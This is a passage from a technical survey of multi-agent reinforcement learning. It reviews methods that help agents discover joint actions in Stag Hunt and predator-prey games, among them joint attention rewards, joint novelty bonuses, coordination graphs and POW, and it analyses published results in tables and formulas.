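The catch rule is looser than in Peysakhovich and Lerer's game, where both agents must step onto the stag's square. With random positions on 25 squares and a stag away from the edges, an agent on the stag has a partner on one of the four neighboring squares 16% of the time, compared with 4% on the stag's own square. This means five lone attempts for every joint catch, rather than 48 under the stricter rule. If diagonal neighbors also count, the partner is close enough 32% of the time. That exceeds the 20% threshold, so hunting would yield more reward than foraging even under random play.

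Lee and colleagues' grid may be larger, which would make catches rarer. On an 8×8 grid, the same two figures are 6% and 13%. Still, agents trained with the joint attention reward probably had more early catches to learn from than they would have had under the strict rule. The looser rule also lets one agent wait beside the stag until the other arrives, so the two don't have to reach the same square in the same step.

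Lee and colleagues describe no penalty for trying to catch the stag alone. If there was none, penalties can't explain why the baselines foraged, but the berries and the rarity of joint catches can. Independent agents also failed without a penalty in Lerer and Peysakhovich's experiment on an 8×8 grid. The StagHunt results therefore support rewarding joint attention when agents rarely experience a joint catch, but they don't show whether the reward would help agents that had learned from penalties to avoid the stag. A penalty could even make the reward backfire, because agents would lose more points if they started visiting the stag before they could coordinate their arrival.

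The proposed mechanism is also untested. Lee and colleagues describe it as a hypothesis. They didn't count how often two agents approached a stag at the same time, or check whether this became more common before the agents learned to hunt. They show attention maps from trained agents, in which both hunters focus on the stag and the area around it, but any pair that had learned to hunt would probably attend to the stag, however it had learned. To show that shared attention came first, the researchers would need maps and counts from early in training.

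The attention reward does not single out the stag, so two agents can avoid the penalty completely by attending to the same berry or the same empty corner. They can also avoid it by spreading their attention evenly over the whole board, since two uniform attention maps are identical. The points from berries and stags discourage useless attention, but they don't favor attending to the stag until the agents have caught some.

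The agents may instead have learned to stay close together. If they attended mainly to their surroundings, as in ColorGather, their attention maps would match best when they stood side by side. PPO would then reinforce moves that kept them together, making it more likely that one agent is beside the stag when the other steps on it. This would still count as coordinated exploration, but a much simpler reward for closeness, which Lee and colleagues didn't try, might also produce it.

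In the fourth game, TaskList, an agent has to complete six tasks in order, such as picking up a key and opening a door, and can do them all alone. Two untrained agents learned faster alongside a trained expert if they had the attention network, and faster still with the joint attention reward. No joint action was necessary, so the reward must have helped in some other way, probably by drawing the untrained agents' attention to the objects that mattered.

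Something similar could happen in StagHunt if one agent began to attend to the stag and its partner followed, although neither starts out as an expert. A useful comparison would reward each agent for attending to the stag whether or not its partner did. If those agents learned to hunt just as well, it would be enough for each to attend to the stag, even at different times.

The method also depends on what the agents can see. All agents observe the same complete board, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation in a workshop version of the paper. If each agent saw only nearby squares, a pair could attend to the same stag only when both were already close to it.

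Nobody appears to have repeated the StagHunt experiment in 2025 or 2026, so the result is still based on five sets of agents per method. The only direct test of the reward in those years was in a study of a different problem, how agents coordinate with partners they haven't trained with.

### Attention as a signal to unfamiliar partners

Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues objected in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (October 2026) that Lee and colleagues had tested agents only with the partners they trained with. Agents that train together may develop an arbitrary convention, such as attending to some irrelevant spot before they act together. This would work for them, but an agent from another training run would not have learned it.

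Chimpanzees show a similar limitation. Tomasello describes an experiment in which pairs of chimpanzees got food only if both partners chose the same box out of several. After many trials, some pairs settled on a box. When the researchers mixed the successful pairs, the new partners took just as long to settle on one, whereas children coordinated faster with each new partner.

Benintendi and colleagues built a game that isolates this problem. Two agents see five cards and score 1 point if they pick the same one. Before picking, they have seven steps in which each can point at cards. Choosing at random succeeds one time in five. Agents that train together can learn to always pick green, but this fails with a partner that has learned to always pick purple.

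Their method, MATE, has three parts. The first is other-play, an existing technique that gives each agent a differently shuffled view of the game in every training episode. On the cards, it shuffles colors and positions, so a rule like "always green" stops working even between training partners. The second part gives each agent its partner's attention map from the previous step as an extra input, translated into the agent's own view, so the agent can respond to what its partner was attending to. Lee and colleagues' agents could not do this.

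The third part ties attention to objects. During training, a detector identifies the relevant objects, and the method adds up each agent's attention over the cells that each object occupies. It then trains the agent to attend to the objects that its partner attends to now or will attend to soon, by minimizing

L = −(1/2T) Σᵢ Σₜ Σₑ qⱼ(e) ln pᵢ(e)

Here T is the number of steps, pᵢ(e) is the share of agent i's attention on object e, and qⱼ(e) is the weight of that object in partner j's present and future attention. The weight shrinks with the time until the partner attends to the object. At a discount of 0.9 per step, an object the partner will attend to in two steps counts 0.81 times as much as the partner's current focus. Unlike Lee and colleagues' reward, this term adjusts the attention maps directly.

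The researchers tested MATE on the card game and two harder games. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples on a 12×12 grid, and they must collect each apple together. In OvercookedV2, two cooks work together, but only one knows the recipe. An "unfamiliar partner" is an agent from another training run of the same method with a different random seed.

| Game | Method | Score with training partner | Score with unfamiliar partner |
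|---|---|---|---|
| Cards | PPO | 1.0 | about 0.2 |
| Cards | PPO with Lee and colleagues' reward | 1.0 | about 0.2 |
| Cards | Other-play alone | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| Cards | MATE | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Level-Based Foraging | PPO | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Level-Based Foraging | MATE | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| OvercookedV2 | PPO | 168 | 104 |
| OvercookedV2 | MATE | 143 | 132 |

In the card task, agents trained with the 2021 reward matched their attention with their training partner but did no better than chance with anyone else. This held at every reward weight from 0.0003 to 1, which supports the objection. MATE needed all three of its parts to beat chance with unfamiliar partners. Without other-play, agents scored perfectly with their training partners but at chance with others. Removing either the partner's map or the object term also reduced scores with unfamiliar partners to chance.

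This doesn't contradict Lee and colleagues' result in StagHunt, because the reward in the card game is easy to find. Two random picks match 20% of the time, and plain PPO already reaches a perfect score with its training partner, so better exploration couldn't have raised that score.

Level-Based Foraging is much closer to a stag grid, since two agents have to reach the same object and act on it together. MATE scored 29% higher than PPO there, even with training partners. When several apples were equally good, MATE's agents attended to the same one and collected it, while agents trained with other-play alone attended to their own surroundings and failed to settle on a target in time. This gives some support to the idea that shared attention helps agents arrive together. Other-play alone can't explain the gain over PPO, because it lowered the score with training partners. But the researchers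 removed the partner's map and the object term separately only on the cards, so it's unclear how much each contributed on the grid. They also didn't test Lee and colleagues' reward there. And because an agent can't collect an apple alone, the experiment can't show whether shared attention would draw agents away from safe solo foraging.

MATE's advantage in OvercookedV2 is less certain. It scored 132 with unfamiliar partners, only slightly above the 125 (with an uncertainty of about 14 points) for PPO with a high entropy bonus, the method from *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs*. With training partners, MATE did worse than plain PPO. Its effect may have been modest partly because the cooks' fields of view overlapped in only about two-thirds of steps, so an agent often couldn't see what its partner was attending to.

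How much the objection matters for a stag grid depends on what the agents have to agree on. With a single stag, hunters from different runs would share a target, but they might still have learned incompatible roles. For example, both might wait beside the stag for the other to collect it. Neither group of researchers paired hunters from different runs.

MATE would also remove only part of the loophole in the 2021 reward. Agents would no longer gain by attending to the same empty corner, because only attention to objects counts. But berries are objects, so two agents attending to the same berry would satisfy the object term just as two attending to the stag would. The designer could leave berries off the list of relevant objects, but would then be telling the agents in advance where the larger reward was.

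## Rewarding joint novelty where agents must be in place at once

Giving agents a bonus for reaching situations they have rarely been in can encourage exploration without indicating where the reward is. Researchers have mostly tested these novelty bonuses on tasks in which agents must occupy certain places at the same time, such as a switch and a doorway. In many of these tasks, an agent can't get any task reward alone. This isolates the discovery problem, because agents can't fail by settling for a plant or avoiding a penalty.

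### Two ways to count visits

The standard count-based bonus, which *PIMAEX* (2025) describes before adding its own reward for influencing others, is proportional to 1/√N(s), where N(s) is the number of visits to state s so far. With several agents, the designer has to choose what counts as a state. A local bonus counts each agent's visits separately:

1/√N(sᵢ)

where sᵢ is agent i's own position. A joint bonus counts how often the whole team has been in a particular arrangement:

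1/√N(s₁, …, sₙ)

Suppose an agent has visited the stag's square 100 times, always alone. The local bonus for going back is 0.1, whether or not its partner is there. The joint bonus is 1 the first time both agents are there at once. Adding the two agents' local bonuses doesn't have the same effect, because the average of the sum depends only on how often each agent is on each square, not on whether they are there at the same time.

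The drawback of the joint bonus is that the agents have many more positions to explore. A grid of 25 squares has 625 joint positions for two agents and 15,625 for three. If positions are random, each agent has visited a typical square 100 times after 2,500 steps, but the pair has been in a typical joint position only four times. The joint bonus therefore lasts 25 times as long as an individual one, but the pair also has 25 times as much to explore. The bonus is also no larger for an untried arrangement with both agents on the stag than for one with them in opposite corners.

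In *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025) study exploration as a goal in itself. They measure it by entropy, which is highest when agents spread their time evenly over the possible states. They expect agents that each maximize their own entropy to coordinate poorly, because none has a reason to take actions that only help another agent explore. They propose maximizing the entropy of the agents' average visits, which works well over short periods because agents can divide the map between them. This could be harmful on a stag grid, since two agents that keep to separate halves never meet.

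Rewarding joint entropy also discourages agents from moving together. On 25 squares, joint entropy is ln 625, or about 6.4, for two agents that roam evenly and independently, but only ln 25, or about 3.2, for two that always move together. Agents that maximize it would therefore be on the stag together in 1 step out of 625, no more often than agents on random squares. The joint attention reward might instead make the agents' visits coincide. Joint novelty should help most where ordinary exploration falls far short of even coverage, because doors block the way or the agents have already settled into a habit.

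### Five bonuses and three treasure hunts

*Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Iqbal and Sha, 2019) is an early comparison of bonuses that depend on what other agents have explored. The agents start in the central room of a grid and look for treasure. In one task they must collect all the treasures between them, so spreading out helps. In another they must all collect the same treasure, and in a third each must collect its own.

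The researchers measured novelty as 1/N^0.7 and combined the agents' counts in different ways. They also built a selector that trains policies for all five bonuses at once. It chooses one set of policies at the start of each episode, increasingly favoring the sets that earn more reward. The table shows the average number of treasures collected per episode over six runs.

| Bonus | Places it rewards an agent for visiting | All treasures, 2 agents | Same treasure, 2 agents | Same treasure, 3 agents | Same treasure, 4 agents |
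|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | New to the agent itself | 0.14 | 2.00 | 2.66 | 1.83 |
| Minimum | New to every agent | 1.62 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| Covering | Newer to the agent than to the average agent | 0.13 | 1.11 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Burrowing | Less new to the agent than to the average agent | 1.98 | 0.98 | 1.80 | 1.99 |
| Leader-follower | Burrowing for one agent, covering for the rest | 0.18 | 1.73 | 3.00 | 2.66 |
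| Selector | Any of the above | 2.00 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 2.54 |

The best bonus for spreading out was among the worst when two agents had to converge. Under the minimum bonus, for example, once one agent has explored a room, the others get no bonus for going there, so they may never learn that it holds treasure. If a single agent found the treasure and the rest stayed away, we would expect a score near 1. The leader-follower bonus rewards the others for going where the leader has been.

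The independent bonus did surprisingly well at convergence, but the task may have been too easy to expose its weakness. The trapdoors, which send agents back to the start, opened less often than in the spreading-out task.

Iqbal and Sha also tried a joint count, which treats the team as one agent. In all three tasks, two agents learned less efficiently with it than with the selector. This is weak evidence against joint novelty in a Stag Hunt, because their agents could collect the shared treasure one after another. The team earned a reward as soon as the first agent found the treasure, so the agents didn't have to discover the value of arriving together.

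### Joint novelty with a tempting alternative

Toquebiau, Benamar and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Intrinsic Motivation for Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested joint novelty on tasks where coordination matters more. Their method combines all agents' observations, estimates how new the combination is, and gives every agent the same bonus. It has two parts, which it multiplies:

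- **Lifelong novelty.** One neural network learns to predict the output of a second network with fixed random settings. Its error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. The bonus rewards moves that increase the error.
- **Episodic novelty.** This part is larger when the current observation differs from those earlier in the same episode.

The researchers added this bonus to QMIX. They compared the combination with QMIX alone and with a local version, in which each agent computes the same kind of bonus from its own observations.

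Their first test is a game on a line in which two agents each move among 40 positions, making 1,600 joint positions. The agents share a reward that peaks at 12 in a small region of the joint space, where both are in the right place. A much broader peak, worth 0, lies in the opposite corner. If the peaks are in exactly opposite corners, the shared reward drops to about −4.8 when one agent moves to its place for the high peak and the other stays at the low one. This resembles a Stag Hunt with a penalty for hunting alone. If each agent makes a single choice between the two peaks, the hunting threshold is about 22%.

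Over 15 runs per method, QMIX alone never earned a positive reward in the hardest version. The local bonus helped it find the high peak more often, and the joint bonus helped even more. With four agents and 2.56 million joint positions, the joint bonus led to the best outcome in 8 of 11 runs, compared with 2 for QMIX alone and none for the local bonus. If QMIX were equally good with and without the joint bonus, a gap as large as 8 to 2 would occur only about 3% of the time.

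Two further tests used agents moving freely in a square arena. In the first, the agents had to push an object to a landmark. QMIX alone failed, but the local and joint bonuses worked about equally well. One agent could push the object by itself, so there was little to gain from exploring joint positions.

In the second test, two agents together earned 10 points per step if both stood on red landmarks, 2 if both stood on blue and 1 if both stood on yellow. If only one stood on blue or yellow, they earned 0.5. Blue is a tempting alternative to red, much like foraging. When both agents are on blue, one that switches to red lowers the shared reward from 2 to 0.5. Switching raises the expected reward only if the partner is on red more than about 14% of the time.

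QMIX alone nearly always settled on blue and occasionally on yellow. With the joint bonus, the agents learned to meet on red in more than half of 11 runs and otherwise settled on blue. With the local bonus, they met on red in two runs, but many of the others ended with only one agent on blue or yellow. Rewarding the agents for exploring separately sometimes left the pair worse off than using no bonus.

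### One number per step

A joint bonus requires something to observe the whole team during training. Jiang, Ding and Lu (2024), in *Settling Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordinated Exploration by Novelty Sharing*, looked for a substitute that independent learners could use. In their method, MACE, each agent sends the others a single number at every training step, the novelty of its own observation, and every agent receives the sum of these numbers as a bonus.

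The experiments used three 30×30 grids with switches and doors, where a door stays open only while an agent occupies a switch. In Pass, one agent must hold a switch so that its partner can enter the target room, and the partner must then hold a second switch to let the first agent in. SecretRoom adds two rooms that lead nowhere, and MultiRoom has three agents. The agents receive no reward until all of them are in the target room, when each gets 100 points.

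MACE also rewards an agent for actions that help a partner explore. If z is the total novelty that the partner goes on to find, with later novelty discounted, this second bonus is

z × ln[p(a | o, z) / π(a | o)]

where π(a | o) is the agent's usual probability of taking action a after observation o, and p(a | o, z) is the probability that it took this action given what the partner later found. Suppose an agent steps onto a switch 20% of the time, but did so in 60% of the cases where its partner went on to find novelty worth 3. Stepping onto the switch then earns 3 × ln 3, or about 3.3. If the partner would have found the same novelty anyway, the logarithm is near zero.

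The researchers trained PPO agents for 40 million steps on Pass and 80 million on the other grids, with five to eight runs per method. Agents rewarded only for local novelty solved none of the three tasks. Sharing novelty and adding the second bonus each improved on local novelty alone, and MACE, which combines them, performed best on every grid. In Pass, the second bonus was highest around the switch that opens the door.

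Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that summing the agents' local novelty can miss a new situation when two agents are in familiar places that they seldom occupy together. This happens on a stag grid. Their novelty measure is 1/N, so two agents that have each visited the stag 100 times would share a bonus of only 0.02 for their first joint visit. The weakness matters less in door tasks because holding a switch lets the partner into squares it has never seen, which raises the partner's local novelty, whereas a joint catch opens no new squares. Door tasks are also easier to time because one agent can wait on the switch for as long as its partner needs.

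### When familiar meeting points lose their bonus

Lifelong bonuses can fail even after agents have learned to meet. *When Intrinsic Motivation Fails*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes how this may happen when a task has several meeting points in sequence. To look for the second, agents must keep passing through the first. Their bonus for the first shrinks with every visit until they have little reason to return, and the team stops coordinating.

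The experiments used two agents on grids with switches, doors and a target room. The agents shared their novelty, either by simple addition or through the full MACE method, and the researchers compared three bonuses:

- **Lifelong:** 1/√N(sᵢ), where N counts visits over all episodes so far.
- **Episodic:** 1 for the first visit to a state in an episode and 0 for later visits.
- **Combined:** the lifelong bonus multiplied by the episodic one.

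| Map | Meeting points | Need to backtrack | Result with the lifelong bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1 | None | Close to the other two bonuses |
| Pass | 2 | Low | Slightly worse than the combined bonus |
| Pass2 and Pass3 | 2 | Higher | Much worse than the combined bonus |

In Pass3, one agent has to go back across the starting area to reach the second door. Performance with the combined bonus stayed high on both Pass2 and Pass3.

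There is some doubt about this explanation because, under the formula, the combined bonus is never larger than the lifelong one, so it can't restore the lost reward for returning to a switch. The combined bonus may instead work by removing the reward for loitering. Suppose an agent has visited a switch 10,000 times and a square in a side room 400 times. Both bonuses are worth 0.01 at the switch. Under the lifelong bonus, the agent can earn about 5 by standing in the side room for 100 steps. Under the combined bonus, it earns 0.05 there once and has to keep moving to earn more.

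These results are preliminary. The paper presents them only as learning curves, doesn't state the number of runs, and describes its theoretical analysis as unfinished. It includes two more maps, SecretRoom and DoubleRoom, but discusses only the four above. Toquebiau and colleagues' experiments provide some independent support: removing either the lifelong or the episodic part of their joint bonus made agents significantly worse at meeting on red. *Intrinsic-Motivation Multi-Robot Social Formation Navigation with Coordinated Exploration* (2025) also combines lifelong and episodic novelty in a bonus that encourages teams of robots to explore new joint positions.

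On a stag grid, the same fading could begin before the agents have met. Each time an agent visits the stag alone, its local bonus for going back shrinks, so the agents may stop returning to the stag's square before they are ever there together.

### Rovers that must converge on one target

With larger teams, a shared bonus gives an agent little information about whether its own movements contributed to the team's exploration. Aydeniz, Loftin and Tumer (2026), in *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration*, address this by comparing what an agent observes with what it would have observed by staying put. Given its teammates' current observations, the comparison is

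log p(current observation) − log p(previous observation)

The algorithm estimates each term by counting similar observations from earlier in training. As defined, the difference is larger for observations that commonly accompany what the teammates observe. However, the published algorithm reverses the sign before converting the difference to a positive reward, so agents earn more for unusual observations and the reward is closer to a novelty bonus than the definition suggests. If an agent's current observation has 3 close matches in memory and its previous one has 9, the reward is about 1.31. With the counts swapped, it is 0.31.

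The main tests use simulated rovers in a continuous area. A target counts as observed only if enough rovers observe it at the same time, and the team receives its reward at the end of a 50-step episode. The researchers ran each method ten times, comparing the new reward with a local one given to each rover for varying its own observations.

The easier version had two targets, and teams of 6, 8 and 10 rovers needed 3, 4 and 5 rovers at a target, respectively. The local reward did moderately well and the counterfactual reward did better. The harder version had one distant target that required every rover in a team of 3, 4, 5 or 6. Rovers with the local reward failed to observe it, but those with the counterfactual reward learned to converge. Combining the two rewards sped up learning in the easier version but helped less in the harder one. Where the local reward failed on its own, the combination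 worked best with a local reward weight of only 0.1.

The algorithm gave the rovers some help in finding the target by multiplying a rover's exploration reward by the target's value when it came within range. This gave individual rovers a reason to go there before the team had ever succeeded. On a stag grid, the equivalent would be a larger novelty bonus near the stag, which might offset a small fine but would also guide the agents to it. Without this help, the counterfactual reward also beat the local one in three other games, including one in which three slow predators chase faster prey.

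### Rewards for influence

MACE's second bonus is one of a family of bonuses that reward agents for their effect on teammates or the environment. *MIR* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a bonus when its teammates' observations become more novel. The paper tests this on grids with doors, keys and switches, where the team earns up to 2 points for speed, but only if every agent reaches the goal. On a 6×6 grid with two agents, the best average reward was 0.80 without any bonus, 1.32 with an existing novelty bonus, and 1.97 when MIR's bonus was added to it. Two other novelty bonuses did worse than no bonus, at about 0.25.

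The task closest to a joint catch comes from Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents share a space with two boxes, and a box hardly moves unless both push it. They earn 100 points for pushing either box to a wall and lose 1 if they run out of time. Their method adds a reward that it computes in three stages:

1. For each feature of the environment, such as a box's position, a learned model estimates how much it changed because of the agents' actions. The method compares the actual change with the average change if one agent had acted at random, and adds up the differences for all agents.
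2. A running total records how much the agents have recently influenced each feature. Further influence on the same feature then earns more.
3. Features that seldom change get extra weight, which shifts attention from the agents' own positions to the boxes.

Suppose each agent has five actions and a box moves one square only if both agents push it. When both push, the box would move only a fifth of the time if one agent acted at random instead, so each agent contributes 0.8 and the total is 1.6. If only one pushes, the total is −0.2. After ten successful pushes in a row, with past influence discounted at 0.99 per step, the next push earns about 15 times as much as the first, so the agents have a strong incentive to keep pushing the same box.

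In tests with five runs per method, only the full method solved the task. QMIX and three exploration methods failed, including one that rewarded influence on the boxes specifically. Removing either the running total or the extra weight for features that seldom change also made the full method fail. *MAGIC* (2026), a newer influence-based method, reports the best average performance among similar methods on standard cooperative games, though those games don't isolate the problem of arriving together.

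Whether this would transfer to a stag grid depends on how the stag behaves. A stag that stays still until both agents catch it changes as rarely as a box, so it would get extra weight. If it chases the agents or wanders, it moves constantly, which would hide the one change that requires two agents.

### Putting the plants and the fine back

On a stag grid, a joint bonus would make an early catch more likely but wouldn't improve the odds that a visit to the stag succeeds. An agent that explores all joint positions evenly still finds its partner there on only 1 visit in 25, so with a 1-point penalty for visiting alone, it loses as much per visit as it would by moving randomly. Thorough exploration therefore gives the agents some experience of catching the stag, but much more of being penalized for visiting it alone. They can benefit only if they learn when to approach the stag, for example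 when their partner is already close to it.

The bonus exceeds the reward from foraging for plants for only a limited time. If foraging earns 0.2 points per step, the bonus has a weight of 1 and agents explore evenly, the local bonus would fall below 0.2 after 625 steps and the joint bonus after 15,625. Peysakhovich and Lerer's agents first updated their networks at about step 16,000. Keeping the joint bonus above 0.2 for a million steps would require a weight of 8, but then the first visit to any joint position, however useless, would be worth more than a stag.

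Oh, Yoon and Kim (2026) show in *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the workable range of bonus weights can be narrow. In a combat game with 27 allied units, a fixed weight of 0.1 performed about as well as their best method, while a weight of 0.3 made the team's coordination collapse. Their method lowers the weight as the team's reward approaches a target. In a Stag Hunt, the designer would have to set this target above what two agents earn by foraging, or exploration would fade as the agents settled on plants.

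Another approach is to allow exploration only when it doesn't reduce the team's reward. Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, argue that simply adding an exploration bonus distorts the task, and that partners may treat a temporary drop in reward as failure and stop cooperating. Their algorithm compares an action's effect on the task reward with its exploration value and learns from whichever is smaller. This protects cooperation that agents have already learned, but it would also protect joint foraging. An agent that leaves a plant and steps on the stag alone lowers the team's reward, so the algorithm would discourage that step even if it was novel.

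## Predators fined for failed captures

A fine for attempting a capture alone can stop a team from hunting even when there is nothing to forage and every agent receives the same reward. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson, 2019) presents a grid game built around this problem, and researchers were still testing algorithms on a version of it in October 2026.

Eight predators hunt eight prey on a 10×10 grid, and the prey move at random. A predator can step in four directions, stay still or, if it is next to a prey, choose "catch". If two predators next to the same prey choose "catch" in the same step, the team earns 10 points, and the prey and both predators leave the grid. If only one predator does, the team loses f points. The eight predators can make at most four catches, for a maximum of 40 points.

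A predator isn't penalized for standing next to a prey, so it can wait there for a partner, which players couldn't do on the stag's square in Peysakhovich and Lerer's grid. Each predator sees the 5×5 block of squares around it, which always includes any partner next to the same prey, but it can't see whether that partner is about to choose "catch".

The predators share every reward and fine, so none can gain at another's expense. If the team fails to hunt, the cause must be how the predators explore and learn.

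### Why catching looks worse than holding back

For two predators next to the same prey, the team's reward in a single step is:

| | Partner catches | Partner does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Catch** | 10 | −f |
| **Do something else** | −f | 0 |

A predator that holds back also loses f points when its partner tries alone, so this isn't quite a Stag Hunt as defined earlier. But it has the same two equilibria, one in which both catch and one in which neither does.

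Suppose the partner doesn't yet prefer "catch" and picks a random action half the time. It has five actions available, since it can't move onto the prey's square, so it chooses "catch" one time in ten. The team's average reward is then 1 − 0.9f if the first predator catches and −0.1f if it holds back:

| Fine | Average if it catches | Average if it holds back | Hunting threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
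| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 8.3% |
| 1.5 | −0.35 | −0.15 | 11.5% |
| 2 | −0.80 | −0.20 | 14.3% |
| 5 | −3.50 | −0.50 | 25.0% |

Once the fine exceeds 1.25 points, holding back looks better to a predator than attempting a capture, even though a joint capture is worth 10 points. This is relative overgeneralisation, and it happens because an attempt succeeds only if the partner also chooses to catch, which is one of its five actions.

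A predator does better by choosing "catch" only if its partner also chooses it with probability above f/(10 + 2f), where f is the fine. This threshold is below 1/2 for any fine, so joint catching is risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. However, an exploring partner chooses "catch" much less than half the time.

Random exploration also affects whether predators learn to catch. Böhmer and colleagues lowered ε, the share of random actions, from 1 to 0.05 over the first 50,000 steps. With a fine of 2, catching next to a partner that doesn't yet prefer it is worthwhile on average only while ε is above about 0.71. That gives the predators roughly 15,000 steps, or 75 full-length episodes, to learn to prefer catching, compared with about 31,000 steps for a fine of 1. With a fine of 4, catching looks worse than not catching even if the partner acts completely at random. The real cut-offs are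 less sharp because the algorithms also learn from stored episodes. By the time ε reaches 0.05, though, a fine of about 0.1 is enough to discourage a predator from catching.

### Adding up values and scoring pairs

Eight predators with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions, far too many to value separately. Value factorisation avoids this by giving each agent a value for each of its own actions and combining them into a team value. VDN adds the agents' values. QMIX combines them with a neural network constrained so that raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. The agents can then maximize the team value by each choosing their own highest-valued action.

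Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent the predators' payoffs exactly. With a fine of 2, switching from holding back to "catch" raises the team's reward by 12 if the partner catches and lowers it by 2 if the partner doesn't. In VDN, the switch must change the total by the same amount in both cases. QMIX allows the amounts to differ, but not an increase in one case and a decrease in the other. Both methods can therefore only approximate the payoffs, and if partners seldom catch in the training data, they give "catch" a low value.

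A VDN team could still hunt perfectly if each predator valued "catch" most highly whenever a partner stood next to the same prey. But training is unlikely to produce this behavior starting from a team that mostly avoids attempting captures.

A coordination graph adds values for pairs of actions. It links some or all of the agents in pairs, and the team's value is

Q(a) = (1/n) Σ fᵢ(aᵢ) + (1/|E|) Σ fᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ)

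where fᵢ values agent i's own action, fᵢⱼ values the combined actions of linked agents i and j, n is the number of agents and |E| is the number of links. For two predators, fᵢⱼ can simply hold the payoff table above. Linking all eight takes 28 pairs with 36 combinations each, or 1,008 pair values in any situation.

To choose their actions, the agents exchange messages:

1. For each action that a linked partner might take, an agent works out the highest value it could add by responding well, and sends the partner these numbers.
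2. The agents repeat this several times, taking into account the messages they have received.
3. Each agent picks the action with the highest total of its own value and the incoming messages.

This is guaranteed to find the best joint action only if the links form no loops, but it often works with loops too. Böhmer and colleagues use the same neural network for every pair, so a joint catch by any two linked predators improves the estimates for all pairs.

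Without a fine, VDN did as well as a graph linking every pair of agents. As the fine rose, VDN's results varied more between runs, and at 1.5 points it failed completely. At 2 points, VDN, QMIX and independent learners all ended with a score of 0, while the fully linked graph learned a near-optimal policy in every run. QTRAN, which scores joint actions, also learned the task but needed much more experience.

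A score of 0 suggests that the predators had stopped trying to catch anything. VDN could solve the game without a fine, so random exploration must produce enough joint catches to learn from. The fine doesn't change the grid or the agents' first random moves, so the score is good evidence that the predators learned to avoid capture attempts.

Training could still fail when the graph linked only some pairs of predators. A line, ring or star links only 7 or 8 of the 28 pairs. With these graphs, some runs found near-optimal policies and others scored 0. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs, the early joint catches were all between predators with no link, so no pair value recorded them. The predators then stopped trying to catch prey, and the linked pairs never received the reward.

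The links can also be learned, as in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where agents learn how much to attend to one another. These agents solved a similar game with fines, and attended more to distant teammates as the fine increased. A central network that only concatenated all the agents' observations could not learn to catch prey once there was a fine. Teams that fail in this game may crowd into a corner of the grid and stop exploring other strategies.

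### Training only on promising joint actions

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Potentially Optimal Joint Actions Recognition for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, keep QMIX's way of combining values but change which experience it learns from. They first tested their method, POW, on a table with three actions per agent:

| | Partner A | Partner B | Partner C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
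| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 | −5.3 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 | −4.0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 7.9 | −1.4 |

The best outcome is for both agents to choose A, but A has the lowest average payoff. The agents acted at random throughout training and tried all nine combinations of actions equally often, so a lack of data could not explain any method's failure. QMIX still chose C for both agents. It estimated the value of the best combination at −8.1, when the true value is 8.

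POW repeats three steps:

1. A separate network estimates the value of each joint action directly.
2. The algorithm marks every joint action that this network rates at least as highly as the team's current choice, within a small tolerance.
3. QMIX trains only on the marked joint actions and ignores the rest.

In the table, POW at first marks the combinations where both agents choose A or both choose C, and later marks only the one where both choose A. QMIX eventually values the best combination at 8.00 and all the others between 7.90 and 7.98, including those whose true value is −12. These errors do no harm because the agents only need the best combination to have the highest value.

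Huang and colleagues then raised the fine in the predator game to 4 and 5 points. The hunting thresholds at these fines are 22% and 25%, so even a completely random partner, which catches 20% of the time, is too unreliable. They compared POW with QMIX, VDN and four more recent methods: QPLEX, a more flexible factorisation; ResQ, which adds a correction for joint actions; and CW-QMIX and OW-QMIX, which use rougher rules to give promising joint actions more weight. The average scores over five runs were:

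| Method | Fine of 4 | Fine of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX, VDN and QPLEX | 0 | 0 |
| OW-QMIX | 8 | 0 |
| CW-QMIX | 16 | 8 |
| ResQ | 40 | 0 |
| POW added to QMIX, VDN or QPLEX | 40 | 40 |

CW-QMIX's average of 16 could come from two perfect runs and three complete failures, so it may have worked well in the runs where it didn't fail. Larger networks helped CW-QMIX and OW-QMIX, but QMIX still failed.

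The researchers prove that POW finds the best joint action, but the proof assumes that the separate network has already learned the true values. On a grid, that network can learn the value of a joint catch only if the predators make some. The researchers made this easier by lowering ε over 500,000 steps, ten times as long as in the original experiments. Longer exploration wasn't enough by itself, since QMIX and VDN had the same schedule and scored 0.

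### Exploring where agents disagree with themselves

Coordination graphs and POW make better use of joint catches, but like the joint value tables that Atif and colleagues tested, they don't directly produce more of them. Joint novelty bonuses are one way to do that. *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues, 2025) proposed another, called EMAX.

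Each agent trains several value estimates on different samples of its experience. While exploring, it picks the action with the highest

average estimate + β × standard deviation of the estimates

where β sets how strongly disagreement attracts it. If an action's reward depends on what a partner does, the samples differ and so do the estimates. Exploration therefore concentrates on situations where the agents may need to coordinate.

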